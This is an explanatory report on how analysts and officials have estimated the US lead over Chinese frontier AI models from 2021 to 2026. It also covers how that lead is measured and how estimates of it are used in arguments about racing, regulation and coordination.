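# Estimates of the US lead over Chinese frontier AI and their effects on policy

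## What a lead in frontier AI means and why its size matters

Nearly all of the world's most capable AI models come from the United States and China, and the American ones have so far been ahead. Analysts and officials usually state the lead in months, and their estimates can differ widely even for a single model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 Pro model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says the model's results on reasoning tests suggested it trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates AI models for the US government, also tested V4 Pro and put it about 8 months behind.

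The two figures came only about a week apart, so events in between can hardly explain the difference, most of which seems to come from the choice of tests. Outside assessments did not settle the matter either. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the distance "feels further" than DeepSeek had admitted, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* likened the model to American ones about half a year old.

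A disagreement of two to five months is large relative to the American lead, which has averaged about seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Anyone who plans policy around the lead has much more or less time to act, depending on which estimate is right.

### The models and who makes them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and models drop out of the category quickly. Epoch AI rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of scored questions or tasks). OpenAI's GPT-4, which led the world in March 2023, scores about 126. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that has been publicly downloadable since January 2025, scores about 139.

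Three American companies are usually in front: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI also build models near the top. China has no such settled group. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM).

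Chinese labs released new models in quick succession in 2026, with DeepSeek's V4 in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on its own index, initially ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer American models, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

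The "US lead" is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese model, whichever companies made them. An individual American company can therefore be behind the best Chinese model even when the US is ahead. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Google was in this position on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months.

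American and Chinese developers also tend to distribute their models differently. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, so the developer can see how people use it, charge for each use, or withdraw it. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and earn money from subscriptions and usage fees. Many Chinese developers release theirs as open-weight models, which customers can run on their own servers and adapt, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described.

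The split has exceptions on both sides. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. ChinaTalk noticed Chinese developers becoming less open, but DeepSeek later released V4 under a permissive license.

Open weights widen the group that the US lead is measured against. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), judged Kimi K3 likely to be both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. If he was right, the American lead over China in the summer of 2026 was also a lead over every government, company or criminal group with enough hardware to run the model.

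### Lag, score gap and forecast

People who ask how far behind China is may be asking for any of several quantities, and these need not move together. An invented example with two dates is enough to separate them. Suppose these are the best scores on some test:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 60 | 48 |
| June 2026 | 80 | 60 |

The *lag in months* is the time since the leading country first had a model as capable as the follower's best model today. In June 2026 the best Chinese model scores 60. An American model first scored 60 in December 2025, so the lag is six months.

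The *score gap* is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. In June 2026 it is 20 points.

A *forecast* of catching up estimates how long China will take to reach the current American score of 80. Chinese scores rose by 12 points in six months, or two points a month. At that pace, China would gain the remaining 20 points in ten months, by April 2027. If its progress doubled in speed, it would take five months. The American score may also have risen by then, so reaching 80 is not the same as drawing level.

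Six months, 20 points and ten months are all correct measurements here, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the gap". This report uses "lag" only for the first type of measurement, the one that gives six months.

Almost every published estimate of the lag depends partly on when it was made. The lag grows by a month for each month without a better Chinese model, then drops when one appears. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore tends to be lower than one made shortly before the release, even if neither country has changed its pace.

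Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how long the leader took to get from the lower score to the higher one. In the example, the Americans gained their last 20 points in half a year. If they had taken two years, the same gap would have meant a two-year lag. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), took those figures as a sign that the US was pulling away. The 18-point gap can't be converted into months from the ranking alone, because that also requires the date when an American model first reached 47 on the same set of tests.

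Part of the apparent widening came from a change in the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering, research tasks and more questions that are not public. The same Kimi model that had ranked fourth on the old version ranked twelfth on the new one. 祁 thought the new tests were a better measure because they are closer to the work people now want from AI, and that may well be right.

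In a July 2026 analysis, scaling01 estimated all of these quantities, calling the lag a "backward-looking gap" and the forecast a "forward-looking gap". Kimi K3 had a preliminary ECI score of about 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models released some months earlier, which put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The strongest American model then known, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had launched in April with an estimated score of 161, so the score gap was between five and six points. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview launched. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave a date of March 2027, 11 months after the launch.

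The lag is the more reliable of the two time figures because it compares models that already exist. A forecast depends on guesses about each side's chips and talent, and about how much AI will speed up research. The ranges in this case were wide, with Z.ai's running from 6.6 to 12.5 months.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that judging whether American companies could safely slow down requires knowing what the gap would become if they did. Today's lag does not settle this, because Chinese models depend partly on China's own chips, data and researchers and partly on American technology that reaches China by various routes. If the American contribution is large, a US slowdown would also slow China, but if it is small, China would keep its pace and narrow the gap.

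### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. A developer with less of it can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many customers. In a single year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

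US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and are meant to preserve that difference. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months and credited it largely to access to advanced chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

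Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, favors the follower. It can pass on some of the stronger model's ability without the expense of developing it from scratch. Developers everywhere do this to some extent, often with their own models. DeepSeek's V4 report describes "on-policy distillation", which the company used to merge several of its own specialist models into one. The dispute between the two countries is about distilling a rival's models. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of sending their models huge numbers of queries to harvest the answers, and Beijing rejects the accusation as baseless.

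### What people conclude from the number

American officials care about the lead because they expect whoever controls the most advanced AI to gain a military and economic advantage that lasts for years. President Trump's AI Action Plan made measuring the lead an official task by directing CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI.

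Models can also improve a lot in a few months. As scaling01 noted, the length of the software engineering tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, had been doubling about every four months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, while the low end of DeepSeek's own estimate was three months. On that trend, a country eight months behind has models that manage tasks a quarter as long as the leader's, and a country three months behind has models that manage tasks about 60 percent as long. These figures assume that the overall lag also holds for software engineering, which it may not.

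What to do about the lead is a separate matter. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible in order to stay ahead of a rival. Coordinating means agreeing with the rival on limits, safeguards or pace that neither side would adopt alone. A country with a lead can also spend it, using the time it has gained for safety work instead of further capability. One might expect the size of the lead to decide between these, but people have argued for opposite policies from both a short lead and a long one:

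| | Race | Slow down or coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lead** | China is only months behind, so the US must push to pull away. | A few months are too little time to make AI safe, so the US needs an agreement with China. |
| **Long lead** | The US is in a strong position and should not let China catch up. | The US is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its place. |

People with similar estimates of the lead have drawn different policy conclusions. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months and wanted Americans to settle their fears about AI in order to pull ahead. Sullivan's estimate of six months is close to Wang's, but he warned of a race to the bottom on safety. He thought China was not ready for an agreement on the pace of development but expected some form of diplomacy in the end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s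 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is "nowhere near that long", he concluded that the US probably needs China's cooperation.

In the bottom row, Anthropic wrote that America and its allies start from "a position of great strength" and mainly need to avoid squandering it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also describes the American position as strong, and gives this as one reason the US has room to slow down.

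The facts in the two rows conflict less than they appear to, because part of the dispute over whether the lead is long or short is about whether to measure it in compute or in months between models. Both arguments that assume a long lead rely on compute. Anthropic called the democracies' lead in compute "substantial", and Parrack put the American advantage at nine to one. The arguments that assume a short lead rely on the months between models. Wang accepted both kinds of figure, estimating that the US had about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months in models. Both can be true, since a country can hold most of the world's chips and still see a rival match its models within a year.

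The choice between the columns depends on other beliefs, above all how much time safety work needs and whether China would make an agreement and keep it. But if talks fail, Lifland's fallback is for the US to develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, and how slow that is depends on how many months behind China would be.

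## How estimates of the lead moved from years to months, 2022 to 2026

Before mid-2024, most people who estimated the US lead put it in years. Since early 2025, most have put it in months, and a few in weeks. Hardly any of them showed how they reached their estimates, and many ran companies or held offices that stood to gain if others believed those estimates.

### Estimates in years

Some of these figures predate the AI boom that ChatGPT's release set off in November 2022. In February 2021, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told a Senate hearing that the US was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*. He was asking the government to speed up work on AI and other new technologies, and a small lead strengthened his case.

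Schmidt's estimate had grown by the spring of 2024, when he told Bloomberg that the US was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity. The interview is excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. His main reasons were China's shortage of chips and American sanctions, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He again gave policy advice alongside his estimate, warning that premature regulation could weaken the American position.

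Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave a similar estimate. In a podcast of April 3, 2024, he said Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" the top American ones (Le 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). He pointed to OpenAI's progress and said that US export controls had hurt Chinese companies, including Alibaba's cloud business. The previous November, Alibaba had called off a plan to spin off its cloud division and blamed the uncertainty caused by the controls.

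Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China and later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said in May 2024 that Americans had had their "ChatGPT moment" 17 months earlier. Chinese users were still waiting for theirs, he said, because no Chinese chatbot had been good enough. Interpreted as a lag, this is at least 17 months, but Lee was describing the products people could use, and Fortune (2024) reported his remarks in an article about the launch of 01.AI's new AI assistant, Wanzhi.

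Other Chinese founders sounded more confident, though their figures were forecasts. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, expected the gap to narrow within one or two years, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024). Another entrepreneur, in a conversation that Geopolitechs translated, said his side was half a year from GPT-4 and should match it by June or July 2024. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so a Chinese company that matched it on that schedule would have been 15 or 16 months behind. Much of the apparent disagreement with Tsai's two years comes from the entrepreneur estimating the time left to catch up, while Tsai estimated how far behind China already was.

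In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that people in China often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He thought Chinese companies would always be followers unless some of them started doing original research.

Liang also estimated the gap in efficiency, which was less common than estimating it in months. He guessed that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. Together that meant four times the compute for the same result. He had less reason than most to promote DeepSeek, because a hedge fund he had founded paid for it and he said he wasn't looking for investors. He said money had never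 been the company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were.

### The first reversals, in late 2024

Two of these people changed their minds before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. In September 2024, Lee put the leading Chinese models six to nine months behind the American ones, NBC New York reported. Four months earlier, he had complained that China had no good chatbot. The two statements may be consistent, since a country can have fairly good models before it has a popular product built on them.

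Schmidt revised his estimate more sharply. While promoting a new book that autumn, he told Bloomberg he had been wrong to believe that China was two to two and a half years behind. Within a couple of weeks, he said, Chinese companies had released models that rivaled the best American ones. He named Alibaba's Qwen and concluded that "they've caught up or they're very close behind" (excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*).

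On November 18, Schmidt went further at Harvard, saying that the US was falling behind, a year after he had told an audience there that it was leading (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He said that he and other experts had expected to hold China back by limiting its supply of chips, and that this "worked for a while", but Chinese companies then seemed to have found enough chips anyway. He also mentioned China's electricity supply and its subsidies for AI companies, and said that the US did not invest in this way.

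Within about half a year, Schmidt's estimate of the US lead had gone from two or three years to none. New models gave him some reason to revise it, but Epoch AI's later measurements don't support such a large change. On Epoch's scale, Chinese models have never been less than four months behind.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the market fall

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and released the full version in December. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was "on par with OpenAI-o1" in math, code and reasoning, and let anyone download and reuse it under a permissive license.

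DeepSeek's published results mostly support this. The table compares R1 with the December 17, 2024 version of o1, using figures reproduced by the Vector Institute and, for general knowledge, by VentureBeat.

| Test | Subject | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Math problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
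| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |

Most of these differences are too small to matter. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's advantage of 0.6 percentage points is less than one problem. o1 was clearly ahead only on the code-editing test.

The method mattered as much as the scores, because OpenAI had not explained in detail how it trained o1. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from the company's existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, without first showing it worked examples. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program scored each solution on whether the final answer was right and in the required format, and training then made the model more likely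 to produce solutions like those that scored above the group's average.

This first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent on AIME during training. It also began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches, none of which the researchers had taught it directly. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed that with example conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1.

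R1 therefore showed that a Chinese company could work out a new American technique for itself and publish it within months. It came out a little over four months after the preview of o1, but less than five weeks after the December version in the table. The preview was weaker than the December version, so the shorter gap is arguably the fairer measure of the lead in released models. But it understates OpenAI's lead in development, because OpenAI had been working on the full model since before the preview came out.

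### What the training cost left out

DeepSeek's estimate of less than $6 million was for training DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 started, though many people heard that it was the cost of building R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

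The report states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes all earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also can't include the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Because it is a hypothetical rental cost, it doesn't measure what DeepSeek paid for its chips or staff.

The omitted costs could be far larger than the figure itself. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but the best guess of industry analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by ChinaTalk, was that the company had access to more than 50,000 chips of the same generation. Renting 50,000 of them for a year at the price DeepSeek assumed would cost about $880 million. Patel was guessing from outside the company, and DeepSeek had admitted to having only 10,000 older chips. Even so, the cost of a final training run is a poor guide to what a company needs to reach the frontier.

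DeepSeek charged customers a low price of $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, and VentureBeat put the saving over o1 at 95 percent.

On Monday, January 27, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's download charts, American technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia lost about 17 percent of its value, or close to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that if strong models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. DeepSeek had published the cost figure behind much of this fear in December and had stated what the figure excluded. The main change in the week before the fall was that many more people had heard of DeepSeek.

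### Estimates in months, 2025

The next day David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, said the US had "somewhere between a three and six month lead". He reasoned that R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. This is one of the few public estimates published with its reasoning, though it rests on a single pair of models and on the date of the o1 preview. In the same interview, reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks defended the administration's plans for data centers and said American companies had grown complacent under the previous president.

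Sacks repeated his estimate of three to six months in June, this time to warn against too much regulation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then clarified that he had meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were still one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*).

Lee also shortened his estimate after R1. In a March 2025 interview, he said China had previously been six to nine months behind the US and "behind in everything" (Free Malaysia Today, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, 2025). He now thought it was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, such as the software engineering that makes AI hardware run efficiently. Lee still ran a Chinese AI company, which stood to benefit if customers thought better of Chinese AI.

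On a visit to Washington in April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first said that China was not behind and then that it was "right behind us", according to Fortune. He never gave a figure for the US lead that anyone could check. The government was rewriting its rules on which countries could buy advanced AI chips, and Huang wanted it to accept that the world had changed since the old rules were written.

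In November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) linked the remark to his frustration with new state regulations in the US. Huang also blamed export restrictions and Western cynicism, and pointed out that Chinese companies could get energy much more easily. He soon softened his claim, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia sells the chips that the export rules keep out of China, and Nolan (2025) noted that Huang might have a vested interest.

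A month later, Huang said that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips but warned against complacency (Fortune, 2025). That can be consistent with near-parity in models. His remarks also suited his interests, since he was trying to sell chips and loosen the rules on selling them.

### January 2026: two views in one week

At a conference in Beijing on January 10, 2026, several heads of Chinese AI laboratories were more pessimistic about China's position than the Americans had been. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, said that "our gap might still be widening", even though some people might think Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He explained that China's success with open models made it look closer to the United States than it was, because most American models were closed.

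The moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 percent and called that very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* gives his figure as "below 20 percent". Lin's main reason was that the US had more compute, which he thought might be ten to a hundred times as much. He said American companies put a great deal of it into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers.

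Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability "quite high". He thought Chinese teams could quickly copy any proven idea and often improve on it. He worried more about whether they would take risks on unproven ideas. Liang had said something similar in 2024.

On January 16, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were "maybe" only "a matter of months behind" (Gülen 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). The gap was smaller than he would have expected a year or two earlier. He doubted whether Chinese companies could move past the frontier as well as catch up with it, according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*.

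Hassabis and several of the Chinese speakers agreed more than the headlines suggested. They thought that China copied well but had yet to show it could lead. Americans in the industry have often stressed how close China is, while Chinese researchers have often stressed how far ahead the US is. Both groups have reason to do this, because a strong rival helps justify investment or lighter rules. The moderator of the Beijing panel, for example, ended it by asking for more money and compute for Chinese AI.

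### Kimi K3 and after

By June 2026 Sacks had left the White House. He now said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead", up from his estimate of three to six months a year earlier, and that every month counted. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he used the figure to oppose an approval agency for AI modeled on the one for drugs, and he still warned against regulation as he had the year before. President Trump was more relaxed, and a Brookings podcast that month opened with a recording of him saying "We are leading China by a lot."

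Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was larger than any recent flagship model from DeepSeek or Zhipu. On the Artificial Analysis index, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat those two on a ranking of front-end web coding.

Within days Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the accepted lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The ranking can be read this way because, if only the latest American models are better, China seems to be behind by only as long as those models have been out.

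In July 2026, estimates of the US lead over the Chinese model K3 ranged from weeks to more than eight months because they measured different things. K3's place on one index doesn't show when an American model first reached its level across many tests. Using Epoch's broader scale, scaling01's July analysis estimated a lag of about five months and forecast that catching up would take eight months or more.

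Others asked how much the remaining difference mattered. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 percent of customers a small gain in knowledge wasn't worth paying ten to twenty times more. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited most of K3's success to talent and resources. She was less sure about Chinese models that had risen in the rankings with the help of distillation, which she compared to teaching pupils to pass tests.

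At a meeting for investors in DeepSeek's latest funding round, Liang said that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In 2024 he had named originality instead. He may have decided that Chinese researchers had since proved themselves, but he was also speaking to investors whose money could buy computing power.

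In September, when newer American models were already ahead of K3, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). On October 5 Jake Sullivan estimated the lead at about six months. He said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to chips abroad bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Sullivan had served in the White House when it introduced the chip controls, so attributing the lead to chips also gives credit to his own policy. At the same event Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that the US was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck", The Harvard Crimson reported.

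The most recent reading, from 祁 in early December 2026, is that the Americans are pulling away.

### How much of the change was real

| Date | Speaker | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | One or two years |
| Spring 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Possibly two years |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | One or two years, as people often said |
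| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Six to nine months |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | None, or very little |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, White House | Three to six months |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | About three months in some core technologies |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | Three to six months |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Nanoseconds" |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "A matter of months" |
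| June 2026 | David Sacks, out of office | Six to nine months |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | Weeks |
| July 2026 | scaling01, analyst | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Jake Sullivan, formerly of the White House | About six months |

Typical estimates of the US lead fell from two years or more in the spring of 2024 to about six months in the autumn of 2026. DW wrote in July 2026 that China had started out "up to five years behind", which would make the drop larger, but it gave no source, and Schmidt had already rejected a five-year figure in 2021.

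The measured lag can't have fallen as much as people's estimates did. Epoch's figures since 2023 range from four to 14 months, so the largest possible fall is ten months. Tsai's estimate of two years was ten months longer than Epoch's longest lag, and Schmidt's upper estimate was almost two years longer. Taken literally, Tsai's estimate put the best Chinese model of April 2024 level with American models from before ChatGPT. On this evidence, much of the shift from years to months came from people correcting an overestimate.

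The early figures may be more defensible than test scores alone suggest, because Tsai and Schmidt may also have had chips, products or research in mind. Lee's complaint about Chinese chatbots in May 2024 also suggests that the models seemed further behind in use than on tests.

Since R1, neither kind of figure has declined steadily. Sacks's estimate rose. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, and the lag shrank again that summer with K3. Sullivan's October 2026 estimate of six months is at the low end of the range Lee gave two years earlier, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

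## The argument that a short lead calls for racing

On March 13, 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek set off a fall in the stock market, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the government's coming AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that America still led in AI, but that DeepSeek showed the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The company asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, more power lines and faster government contracts, and presented these as ways to keep the lead.

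American officials and company heads have made much the same argument ever since. Its premises are that the lead is short, that being first brings large military and economic gains, and that China would not match American restraint. If all three are true, any slowdown would lose the US a lead it badly needs, so it should develop AI as fast as it can.

### The case in its holders' words

The argument does not need an exact figure for the lead. OpenAI rated R1 "at best on par with several US models" and saw its release mainly as a sign of how close the contest had become. It added that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked four technology executives how far behind China was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought American models were still the best in the world but said the lead was "not a huge amount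 of time", according to Fox Business' *US barely ahead of China in artificial intelligence arms race*.

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, and had just released one of the models that made the lead seem shorter.

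When the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, it said on its *AI Action Plan* page that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. The plan's introduction, as quoted by Asia Times, was stronger, citing "military benefits" and comparing the contest to the space race. David Sacks, then still at the White House, said the US had to win to remain the leading economic and military power (Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* has the full statement). President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins."

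Supporters of racing have offered two explanations for why a few months would matter so much. The first is that progress compounds. OpenAI predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would create a "flywheel" in which productivity and prosperity lead to more innovation. It also wrote that improving a model takes less and less time. If so, a six-month lead could matter far more in a few years than it does today, because each month would contain more progress.

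The other explanation is that customers get locked in. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that the main factor in the race was "whose technology is more broadly adopted by the rest of the world" (PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations*). A country that has built its hospitals, offices and data centers around one supplier's chips and software will find it expensive to switch.

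At least one of these explanations is needed, because a short lead is hard to reconcile with large gains. Since 2023, having the better model has never been an advantage for much longer than a year, so something has to be different for the next lead to be decisive. Compounding would make a difference, but it is a prediction. Lock-in is familiar from other technologies, but it depends on model quality and also on price, trust and salesmanship, which a lag in months doesn't measure.

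OpenAI argued that China was unlikely to respect other countries' copyright laws when training its models. It said that if Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Trump agreed when he presented the Action Plan, saying that nobody could pay for every article and book a model learns from and that "China's not doing it". *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, by Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, connected his remark to the dispute over copyright.

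Others have based this premise on how Beijing behaves in talks. Before Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quoted an analyst who said China had used AI safety meetings with the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States. China often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected no better of the new summit, writing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety".

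This is reasonable evidence that China won't volunteer restraint. It is weaker evidence about how China would answer a serious offer of reciprocal restraint, since a government can waste a general discussion of safety and still respond to a bargain. Trump has also claimed that China has no AI restrictions at all, which is wrong. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed Standard AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* noted that China has published several frameworks on AI risks, including misuse in weapons, although their measures are optional. China has also had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, mostly about what they may say.

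### What counts as a slowdown

People who make this argument have used it against proposals ranging from a complete halt in AI development to ordinary regulation. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures in early 2025. It argued that such laws benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) went partway toward this by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI funds.

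All four executives at the May 2025 hearing urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). "We need the space to innovate and to move quickly," Altman said (Tech Brew, 2025). Otherwise, he said, people would use a better product from someone "not stymied in the same way". Two years earlier, he had asked lawmakers to regulate AI (Axios, *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill*, 2025).

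Altman later changed position again. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The American lead was still short by most estimates, so Altman had drawn opposite conclusions from similar leads within a year and a half. Presumably he had changed his mind more about the danger than about China.

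Trump turned the idea down the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead and he wanted "to keep it that way". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but warned that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Sacks replied to the company heads that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This was probably a taunt. If American companies agreed, the lead Sacks had been defending would shrink, as it would if Congress ordered them to stop.

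In November Trump was slightly more open to regulation. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," so long as regulations did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). That condition is looser than a ban on any slowdown, since a rule could reduce the US lead without putting the country in second place.

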